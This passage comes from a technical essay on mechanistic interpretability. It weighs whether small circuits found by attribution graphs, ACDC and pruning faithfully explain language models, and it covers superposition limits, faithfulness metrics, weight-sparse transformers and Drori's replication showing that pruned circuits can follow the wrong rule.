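A spread-out computation is the hardest of these to establish, because nobody can try every small circuit. There are more than $10^{28}$ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Even a partial search takes a lot of computation, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out, so researchers rely on shortcuts that can miss a circuit. The evidence for a spread-out computation is therefore usually that several good searches have failed. Networks with a known structure, such as the one that checks for an odd number of ones, are an exception.

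The word "reasonable" in the table also matters, because if anything can be a unit, every network has a circuit with one node, the whole network. Gibson raises a related worry about SAEs. If several heads behave independently, giving each combination of behaviours its own feature takes exponentially many features. Twenty heads that each either act or don't act have $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million. A feature for each combination would make every circuit tiny, but a reader would learn less from such a circuit than from a list of the 20 heads. So claims about whether a computation is spread out only make sense relative to units that recur across many inputs.

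### Steps that the graph leaves out

Anthropic's attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt shows that the model copied "Sally" but not why it attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues give a second example, where the graph leaves out more. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features on the "B" option but didn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as the right year. Searching by hand, the team found three features that are active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role in the answer, though the graph had no edge for this step.

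Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added much of what was missing. Their method breaks down a head's attention scores. If the residual stream at the current position (the query side) is a sum of features $u_i$ with activities $a_i$, and at the earlier position (the key side) a sum of features $v_j$ with activities $b_j$, the score is

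$$\sum_{i,j} a_i \, b_j \, u_i^\top W v_j$$

plus terms for biases and for activity that the features miss. $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. If a query feature has activity 2, a key feature has activity 3, and $u_i^\top W v_j$ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. One can then sort the pairs by size and read off the largest.

We also need to know which heads carried a given edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this growth by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. However, edges that pass through an MLP block are then no longer linear, and may describe little beyond the prompt being studied.

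On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combine two heuristics, attending to any name and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only where they feed those heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. On the multiple-choice question, the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for choosing an option.

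When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads respond if the stated colour fits the banana and others if it clashes. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. Anyone who had filled the gap in the older graph with that guess would probably have been wrong.

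The repair is partial. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so a full explanation needs to cover why it did not attend elsewhere, and the method does not automatically identify which of those other positions matter. The analysis of the "Sally" example also left out the effect of word order on attention. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens when the team tried to trace how the "correct answer" features arise.

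The "Sally" intervention also needed roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when the team held the attention of the other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads compensate for the ones they alter, much like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Some of the computation's apparent spread across heads may therefore come from the network's response to the intervention.

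Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, which is partly why Haiku answers. But the graph doesn't show this, because every edge from an inactive feature is zero. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They have no general way of choosing which of the tens of millions of inactive features to examine.

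This problem depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation does nothing to a part whose output is already zero. Interchange ablation using a prompt about Michael Batkin introduces the "can't answer" signal, which should change the answer. ACDC with a well-chosen pair of prompts could therefore find a suppressed part that an attribution graph leaves out.

### Units that fit badly

The garbled request for malware is a different case. Ameisen and colleagues think that error nodes dominated its graph because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text. One way to check is to trace the same prompt using neurons, the units Arora and colleagues use, because neurons reproduce the MLP blocks exactly and leave no error. A small neuron circuit would indicate that the transcoder was the problem, while a large one would make it more plausible that Haiku's processing of garbled text is spread out.

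Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. If the model has one general step for producing "during", a feature circuit for the whole task would split that step into many nodes and make the task look more complicated than it is.

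A replication by Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows how much an explanation can depend on the units chosen for it. Its researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and studied the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", a version of the year task from the ACDC experiments. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied this task in 2023 and found neurons that compare years. For any starting year, these neurons lower the scores of earlier years and raise the scores of later ones.

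The researchers at Goodfire took the most influential features for 1711 and tested them on about 100 starting years. One of the strongest promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributes only when the war begins between 1706 and 1714, and a third only when it begins in 1711. Other features promote even numbers or multiples of five, and one promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

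Taken alone, the narrow features suggest that GPT-2 small looks up each year separately, while the neurons suggest that it applies a general rule. Goodfire's results don't settle which is closer to the truth. The features came from a single prompt, and choosing them over many prompts might have given clearer results. The test also measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation, and that effect sometimes didn't match the kind of text on which the feature is most active. Still, such a narrow feature makes a circuit small for one prompt but large for the task, and the narrowness may come from the transcoder rather than from GPT-2 small.

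Another replication on GPT-2 small failed even though its circuits were small. The researchers used gradients to score SAE features, kept the top ones at each stage of the network, and tried to read the result as an explanation of the next token. The top feature matched the model's prediction on only two of the five prompts they tried. The predictions were a closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". In both cases, the features that fed the top feature most strongly were a couple whose meaning the researchers couldn't make out and one that promoted casual exclamations.

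They attributed the result to the units, because each SAE describes one stage of the network separately, and they cited Anthropic's success in explaining addition with features that span layers. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only five prompts, and Anthropic also used a different model and tracing method. The case does show that size is a poor test of success, because a search that keeps only the top few features always returns a small circuit, whether or not it explains anything.

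### Gibson's argument

Gibson's case against circuit tracing goes beyond these particular failures. It comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers design circuit searches to return the fewest parts that account for an input.
2. A network combines many parts on every input.
3. So when a search returns a small circuit, the smallness reflects the search and not the network.

The first premise is largely true, and some researchers say so. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components and lists among its aims using as few of them as possible to process any input. SAEs and transcoders are trained with a penalty on feature activity, and ACDC deletes any edge whose removal has little effect on the network's output.

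But these methods also have to keep the output, or the network's activity, close to the original. If cutting any edge ruins the output, ACDC returns the whole graph. So a small circuit that passes a demanding test of output match shows that those parts of the network are enough when the rest are ablated in that way. The preference for small circuits can still hide everything else the network does. The circuit may leave out a second copy of the same mechanism, thousands of small contributions, or parts that push the output the other way, such as the negative name movers that ACDC tends to miss. The first premise therefore supports the claim that a small circuit may understate how much of the network is in use, but not the claim that the circuit is only an artefact.

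The second premise is stronger than what Gibson wrote, which was that there is "no reason to think" a network uses a sparse set of parts on any given input, and that it might use hundreds. The argument needs the stronger premise, because if we merely don't know how many parts a network uses, it follows only that a small circuit *could* reflect the search. Measurements of density don't establish the premise for language models, since they give only upper bounds, although reproducing most of the output distribution has so far taken far more edges than reproducing the top token. The premise is true of the network that checks for an odd number of ones, but it can't hold for networks in general, because it is false of the one that stores each capital in its own neuron.

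### Computing more functions than there are neurons

The reply to Gibson was that, with known methods, a layer can carry out more computations than it has neurons only if few of those computations are in use at once. These methods perform computation in superposition, which is harder than storing many features in few neurons. Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves an exponential gap between the number of features a layer can store and the number it can compute with.

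Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give an example in which a layer has to compute, for every pair of input features, whether both are on. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0). With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. Each neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative.

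Alternatively, each neuron can help compute the answers for many pairs. Suppose only 10,000 neurons each read a random 5% of the features. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1, and again outputs zero if the result is negative, so it is active when at least two of its features are on. About 25 neurons will read both features in any given pair, and their average output serves as the answer for that pair.

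If A and B are on and everything else is off, all 25 neurons output 1, so the average is 1, as it should be. If A and C are on and B is off, the answer should be 0. About one in 20 of the neurons that read A and B also reads C, so the average is around 0.05, which is close enough. But if A is on with 19 other features and B is still off, each of the 25 neurons receives 1 from A and about 0.95 from the others, and after subtracting 1 the average is about 0.95. That is almost the same as the average when A and B are both on and little else is, so the layer's output no longer reliably distinguishes the two cases.

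The example supports the reply, but it also shows that "few" depends on which units are counted. If five features are on, false readings are at most about 0.2 on average, which is tolerable. Ten of the nearly half a million pairs are then true, but about 226 neurons are active. A circuit for this input would have ten nodes if the units were pairs and a couple of hundred if they were neurons.

With more than one layer, the limits are tighter. *Circuits in Superposition 2* considers a network with $D$ neurons per layer that has to hold many small, separate circuits, each of which would need $d$ neurons per layer on its own. If $z$ of them are active at once, the largest number the network can hold without serious errors in any of them is roughly

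$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The trouble is that active circuits leak signals into inactive ones through the neurons they share. In the next layer, this activity leaks back into the active circuits as noise.

GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. If each circuit needs four neurons per layer, 768 circuits fit without sharing neurons. By the formula, sharing could raise this to about 590,000 circuits if one is active at a time, or 5,900 if ten are. With 28 active, the limit falls to about 750, and sharing no longer helps. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and they assume that every circuit has to work on every input. If it's enough for the average error to be small, the limit falls as $1/z$ instead of $1/z^2$, where $z$ is the number of active circuits, and far more circuits can be active. But *The Ball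 and the Box* (2026) notes that a layer can have an expected error fraction below $10^{-21}$ and still fail on most inputs.

A practical test suggests that the formula is optimistic for small networks. *Rotations in Superposition* describes a hand-coded network with 1,000 neurons per layer and 557 circuits of four neurons each, where only 250 would fit without sharing neurons. When switched on, each circuit repeatedly rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own angle. With one circuit active at a time, all 557 beat a trivial guess for the first two rotations. With two active, all of them did so for only the first rotation. With three, at least one circuit failed immediately on some input. On average the circuits worked for more rotations, but once the errors grew large enough to activate idle neurons, they spread quickly through the network.

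Gibson answered that "few" needs a number. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so a network that carries out more computations than it has neurons could run thousands of them at once and still count as sparse. A search for the smallest possible set will also tend to underestimate the true number. The formula gives Gibson's answer some support. At the break-even point of 28 active circuits, with four neurons in each of 12 layers, 1,344 circuit neurons are in use, and the scheme spreads each of them over several real neurons. Even this small number of circuits has far too many parts for a person to read one by one.

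The reply also applies only if the network carries out more computations than it has neurons, which may not be true of GPT-2 small. In *Rotations in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq reports very early results from splitting the weights of models like GPT-2 small into independent pieces. The pieces in a layer rarely outnumbered the neurons. If that holds up, these models have little need for computation in superposition, so its limits can't be what forces them to use few parts at a time. *The Ball and the Box* argues that having far more features than neurons is consistent with several mechanisms, so the number of features alone doesn't show that a network computes in superposition.

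Even when a network computes in superposition, training may not find the solutions that theorists design. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, with about two inputs active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, it computed all 100 approximately. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. This is close to the theoretical designs, though two active functions can still occupy about a fifth of the neurons.

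Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a small trained network that assigns each token a short random code and marks every position covered by the codes of the active tokens. It then gives high scores to tokens whose whole code is covered. As the active codes cover more positions, another token's code is more likely to be covered by accident. So this network, too, depends on few tokens being active at once, though Gibson found that the limit is soft. An earlier construction, in *Ping pong computation in superposition*, avoids errors altogether by allowing exactly one active circuit.

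*Compressed Computation* (2025), by contrast, found that a network trained on the task of computing pairs learned a dense circuit. For any pair of inputs, its neurons fall into four classes according to how they respond to the two, and a weighted sum of the classes gives roughly the right answer. So the computation for a single pair can be spread over the whole layer even when the inputs are sparse. *Computation in Superposition* found that a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames reproduced the hand-designed mechanism only in part. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that what small networks learn depends on their architecture and on how training measures error.

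The reply therefore only partly answers Gibson. It gives a good reason to expect a network with more computations than neurons to run few of those computations at once. But it does not show that language models are such networks, or that running few computations would involve few neurons.

### Whether a failure on one task counts against a success on another

Whether finding no small circuit is a failure of the method depends on why it found none. A weak search makes circuits look larger than they need to be, so its failure on one task is no reason to doubt a small circuit found on another. If one computation really is spread out, others in the same network may not be. For example, a network could check whether its input has an odd number of ones in one part and store capital cities in another, and a good method should return a large circuit for the first task and a small one for the second.

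A gap in the method is more worrying, because it is also present when the method appears to succeed. The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt also holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say that they concentrated on cases where attention was not central, so their successes are not a random sample of what Haiku does. The gap is also hard to spot from the graph alone. Readers can see that something is missing when error nodes dominate, but the "Aunt Sally" graph has a strong, direct edge from "Sally" to "Sally" and looks complete. The failure on that prompt is a reason to check attention separately in every other graph, even one that looks complete.

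Gibson concludes more broadly that a method that fails on one task never explained the network. But a failure can also count in a method's favour, because it shows that the search does not return a small circuit for every task. If it did, even for tasks where we know that the computation is spread out, its small circuits would not count as evidence. Some searches may still find small circuits too easily, since *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that pruning can produce a circuit that does well even on a nonsensical task.

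## Whether a circuit that reproduces the output explains it

If a search can find a small circuit for a nonsensical task, it may also find one for a sensible task without finding the steps the network takes. So how much we can learn about the network from a good score depends on what the score measures and how the search found the circuit.

### Output match, necessity and mechanism

Output match is the ratio that Arora and colleagues used for subject-verb agreement, $\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$, where $m$ measures how well the circuit $C$, the full network $M$ and the fully ablated network $\varnothing$ do the task. If $M \setminus C$ is the network with only the circuit ablated, then

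$$\text{necessity} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

and a perfect circuit scores 1 on both. Say the full network has a margin of 4 between two answers, the circuit alone has 3.6, the network without the circuit has 0.8, and the fully ablated network has 0. Then output match is 0.9 and necessity is 0.8. (Arora and colleagues report one minus this necessity score, so in their tests a good circuit scores near 0.)

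*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies both tests to 75 circuits. All but two kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on their own. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. Each circuit also did better than 100 random circuits with the same number of edges, so size alone doesn't explain the results. But the random circuits didn't come from a search, so this comparison can't rule out that the search assembled something the network doesn't use.

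Testing whether a component is necessary can mislead in two ways. Heads that do the task can look unnecessary if others take over when they are ablated, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 small do. A component can also be necessary without doing anything specific to the task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did IOI well after they ablated any single MLP block except the first. The first block probably does general processing of the tokens that many tasks rely on, in which case knowing that it is necessary does little to explain how the network picks the right name.

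The word "faithfulness" adds to the confusion. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, point out that researchers use it for two different goals. Some want the parts that help the network do a task, while others want every part with a strong effect, including those that make the answer worse. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. If $f(C_k)$ is the output match of a circuit with a share $k$ of the network's edges, the scores are

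$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left| 1 - f(C_k) \right| dk$$

which they estimate from circuits of ten sizes, the smallest with 0.1% of the edges. A circuit with twice the network's margin has $f = 2$, which raises the first score, where higher is better. The second, like Wu and Barez's score, penalises it as much as a circuit with no margin at all. Mueller and colleagues suggest the second score for anyone who wants to explain the network's full algorithm. But even a perfect CMD of 0 means only that the margins agree.

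Neither formula measures mechanistic faithfulness, which requires a circuit to respond as the network does to new inputs and to changes in its parts. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms. One program can sort a list by swapping neighbours and another by splitting the list and merging the halves, and both return the same result. Explaining the first program by describing the second would get every step wrong, but comparing the sorted lists would not reveal the error. With neural networks, the two mechanisms may also give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, which is why Olah, who works at Anthropic, considers the problem so serious.

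### A perfect match by cancellation

Imagine a network in which five parts add to the margin between two answers, and a circuit that consists of the third part alone.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | +6 | 0 |
| Part 2 | −5 | −5 |
| Part 3 | +4 | +4 |
| Part 4 | −3 | −3 |
| Part 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Full network | 4 | −2 |
| Circuit (part 3 only) | 4 | 4 |

On the first prompt, the circuit's output matches the network's exactly, but the circuit omits the two largest contributions. On the second prompt, part 1 falls to 0. The network's output now favours the other answer by 2, while the circuit's output still favours the original answer by 4.

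The necessity test does not reveal this problem either. Removing part 3 on the first prompt leaves 6 − 5 − 3 + 2 = 0, so the circuit gets a perfect score on that test. When the output is the sum of the parts' contributions, removing a circuit subtracts exactly what it contributes, so the output match and necessity scores are always equal. The two tests give separate information only where parts interact, as the name movers and their backups do. In a transformer, the last contributions to the residual stream add up in this way, apart from the rescaling step.

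Whether a search returns such a cancellation depends on its method. A search that tested the parts one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would keep all five if its threshold were below 2, because removing any one of them would change the margin by at least 2. A search that adjusts the whole set at once can go straight to part 3. It is also more likely to find a cancellation in a larger network, because even 20 parts have more than a million subsets, and some of them will probably match the total by chance.

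Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for IOI against a naive version without the backup or negative name movers. The naive circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they preferred. The naive circuit is therefore better by output match alone, even though it omits two heads that have a large effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues could tell it was worse only by ablating the same heads in the naive circuit and in the full model, which reduced the naive circuit's performance much more.

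### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Training networks with fewer connections might make their circuits more trustworthy. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single dimensions) of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many channels.

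Gao and colleagues tested the models, which had been trained on Python code, on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single place where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

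To find a circuit, they gave each node a switch and trained all the switches together by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed. The training minimised

$$L(C) + \lambda |C|$$

where $L(C)$ is the circuit's average error on the task (cross-entropy), $|C|$ is the number of nodes left on, and $\lambda$ sets how much small size counts. Nodes that are off output their average over the training data. The usual target was an error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Nothing in this formula compares the circuit with the original network. The search rewards a circuit for doing the task well, whether or not it does the task as the network does.

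Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well. For the same error on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges. When the researchers fixed every node outside a circuit at its average, the circuit still did the task, and when they ablated only the circuit's few nodes, the rest of the network did it badly. The search looked for circuits that pass the first check, so the second is more independent. But as the five-part example shows, a circuit can pass both and still be wrong.

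Better evidence comes from three circuits worked through by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

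Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If the model works this way, it should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket over 10 tokens. When Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, it did close long nested lists with a single bracket. They could also make it put two brackets after a flat list by adding an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment.

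These tests check more than whether the outputs match, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find it, and the full network made them. Similarly capable dense models also made mistakes on the long lists. But Gao and colleagues picked the three circuits because they looked simple, so the successful predictions do not show that the circuits for the other tasks would predict behaviour as well. They also write that their circuits are "not fully faithful" by the standard of causal scrubbing, a more demanding test.

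### Drori's replication

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Jacob Drori, February 2026) replicates this work on smaller models and then tests whether the circuits reflect what the models do. Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse two-layer transformers on simple stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a sentence like "when leo ran to the beach", to choose "him" or "her" in a simplified version of IOI, and to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

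The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one for the same error. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In the IOI circuit, for example, one node was positive when the first name was female and negative when it was male, and lowered the score for "him".

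Drori then made up a nonsensical version of the "he" or "she" task, in which the circuit had to output "is" after a sentence with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. Pruning found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar error, and Drori calls it somewhat reassuring that the nonsensical task needed a larger circuit. But the network was never trained to complete sentences this way, so pruning must have built the behaviour out of parts that do other things. This was probably easier because the network already distinguishes male from female names, so the circuit only has to connect that distinction to the wrong words.

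Comparing the circuit with the full network would show that they don't match in this example, because the network presumably does not do the nonsense task at all. The example therefore tests how far the search can create behaviour that the network lacks. The results on tasks that the network does perform are more worrying.

One circuit that chooses between "he" and "she" has a single attention head. In the full network, this head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit leaves out the nodes that set this pattern, so its head attends equally to every word. The circuit still chooses the right pronoun because the nodes the head copies from are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so an average over the whole sentence mostly reflects the name. The circuit therefore doesn't show that the full network uses attention to pick out the name.

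Drori also compared what individual nodes do before and after pruning. One node in an IOI circuit detects the gender of the first name and adjusts the pronoun to match. In the full network, the node's activity at the last word doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be adjusting the pronoun this way. Another node, in a circuit for the punctuation task, identifies questions, but in the full network it doesn't distinguish them from statements. Pruning can cause such changes because it ablates most of a node's usual inputs. The connections in the diagram are real weights, but the labels describe what the nodes do in the pruned network.

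A third node was negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the full network. This case seems milder, because the node may distinguish the two genders in both, and a shift in its baseline could explain the change.

### The right answer by the wrong rule

Drori's most direct test of mechanism used new inputs. The IOI prompts for pruning always had one male and one female name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Two rules give the right pronoun on all of them:

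- use the gender of the first name
- use the opposite of the second name's gender

The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

The full network got 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender prompts right, so it must mainly follow the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. These circuits followed the second rule, even though they did well on every kind of prompt used in the pruning.

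These circuits may arise because the network gives the second rule a little weight. That could explain the network's own drop from 89% to 81%, since the two rules would favour the same answer on opposite-gender prompts and different answers on same-gender ones. A circuit with only the second rule would then contain a real but minor part of the computation, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the whole. Drori did not test this. Whether or not it is the cause, someone who relied on such a circuit would predict the opposite of what the network does on most same-gender prompts.

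Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably remove this error, since the second rule would then fail. But choosing those prompts requires knowing which two rules to tell apart, which was easy here because the task is simple enough to list the obvious candidates. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, so a researcher who ran the search once could have found either rule.

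### How rescaling helps a weak signal

Before a transformer turns the residual stream into scores for the next token, layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. This can make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose the final vector in the full network has length 10, and 1 unit of it points towards the right answer. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces this signal to 0.1. Suppose pruning then removes most of the network and leaves a vector of length 1, with 0.5 pointing towards the right answer. This vector is already the standard length, so its signal stays at 0.5. The circuit's preference for the right answer is then five times as strong as the full network's, even though the circuit produced only half as much signal before rescaling.

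Drori confirmed that the vectors entering the last rescaling step were smaller in the pruned models, then repeated the search with the scaling factors fixed at their values in the full network. In the example, this would divide the circuit's 0.5 by 10 and leave a signal of 0.05. Reaching a given error then took much larger circuits, so part of the original circuits' apparent sparsity had come from this amplification.

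However, fixing the scale did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. For the larger of two sparse models, more of the circuits handled same-gender prompts correctly, but for the smaller one fewer did. Drori found this surprising and suspects that the search settings, which were tuned separately for each model, may have contributed.

Gao and colleagues' method can also turn a weak preference into a confident answer. After pruning, they fit a scale factor and a shift to the circuit's final scores, because the circuits' probabilities are often badly calibrated. They write that it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

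### Masks on random networks

The worry that a search can create what it finds predates circuit tracing in language models. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took image classifiers with random weights and searched for a mask that set some of the weights to zero, without training any of them. With a good mask, the networks correctly classified 86% of handwritten digits and 41% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives about 10%. The researchers concluded that "masking behaves like training".

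In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each random weight a score and used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. They improved the scores by gradient descent without changing the weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found a part of a random network that was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 network and had fewer weights.

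Their explanation is that a large network has an enormous number of parts to choose from. If a randomly chosen part has a tiny probability $q$ of doing the task well, and there are $S$ parts, the probability that none of them does is roughly

$$(1 - q)^S$$

which shrinks towards zero as $S$ grows. With only 40 weights to keep or drop, there are about a trillion possible parts. Even if only one in a billion worked, one would expect about a thousand that do. (The calculation treats the parts as independent, which they aren't, since they share weights.)

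The commenter who compared such a search to finding a screw in a heap of metal had asked whether this was just the lottery ticket hypothesis. Drori answered that it was not. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains small parts that learn well when trained on their own, whereas the masked networks perform well with no training of their weights. Ramanujan and colleagues draw the same distinction. The commenter conceded the point, agreeing that finding a piece of metal that can be made into a screw is a lot easier than finding a finished screw.

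Although the concession settles what the hypothesis means, the comparison with the screw is still useful. Someone who finds a screw in the heap can learn how screws work by looking at it, but can't conclude that it was holding the heap together. Similarly, we can study a pruned circuit and correctly understand how it gets the answer without knowing whether the full network gets it the same way.

The results for random networks also apply more to some circuits than to others. Masks select individual weights, of which modern networks have millions, and this allows far more ways to fit the task than selecting 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues also picked their heads by tracing each group's effect on the next, not by trying sets until one matched the output, so the match is stronger evidence than if they had selected for it.

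One can measure how readily a search finds spurious circuits by running it where there is no real circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues did this with "reset networks", in which they shuffled parts of the attention matrices and the MLP biases. The shuffling destroys what the network has learned but keeps many statistics of its activity, such as the average size at each layer. They argue that if a search still finds a circuit that does the task, it is likely to add spurious parts to circuits in normal networks too. *Break It Down* (2023) uses a similar control, training the same masks on models with random weights. Drori's nonsense task keeps the trained network and changes the task instead. This seems the more demanding control, because a trained network has many useful features from which a search can build a circuit.

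### How far the criticism reaches

Drori's circuits differ slightly from those of Gao and colleagues, who replaced ablated nodes with their averages. Drori replaced them with zeros after finding that this usually gave much smaller circuits. A commenter who had also worked on such circuits was surprised and reported generally seeing the opposite. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often change a circuit's score significantly.

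In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Nobody has shown that Gao and colleagues' circuits fail the same tests as Drori's. Gao and colleagues argue for averages on the grounds that pushing a network into an unnatural state should harm its performance much more often than help it, so a circuit that still works is probably sound. This is reasonable for an ablation chosen in advance, but a search tries many combinations of ablations and keeps those that score well, so it will tend to find the rare ones that help.

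Another commenter, who works on splitting networks' weights into components, described this as a general problem and had seen similar things in their own work. They said that in a large graph, one can get almost any output with very few nodes by ablating important parts whose effects cancel out, whether those parts are replaced with zeros or with averages. They proposed ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts outside the circuit instead of all of them at once.

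Gao and colleagues also had a reason not to use interchange ablation. In one of their tasks, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activity between them leaves the name intact. The part of the circuit that copies the name then seems to play no role, although the network needs it. They found that interchange ablation made good scores much easier to get but produced less satisfactory circuits.

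It is also unclear what should count as a missing part. Drori ranked the nodes of the full network by how much the error rose when each was ablated, then checked how many of the top 20 were in each circuit. All the circuits did poorly on this test. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no recognisable meaning, so they may only keep the network's activity in its normal range. If so, a circuit could leave them out and still describe the interesting steps correctly.

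Drori criticises the pruning method but leaves open whether training with sparse weights makes networks easier to understand. The two issues are hard to separate in practice, because the sixteenfold difference in circuit size is a result of pruning. If a more faithful search found larger circuits in both kinds of model, the sparse one might or might not keep its advantage. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, adapting the pruning to it, and repeating the comparison.

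Attribution graphs may have less of a problem here. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by each node's calculated influence on the output, rather than searching for a combination of nodes that reduces the error on a task. The fixed rescaling factors also prevent the circuit from amplifying a weak signal. Drori expects these graphs to be more faithful, for roughly the first reason, but adds that someone should check, preferably by looking for prompts where a graph leads to a wrong prediction.

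The transcoder behind such a graph can still introduce a false mechanism before anyone prunes it. Olah's toy example is a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, with one neuron for positive values and another for negative ones:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

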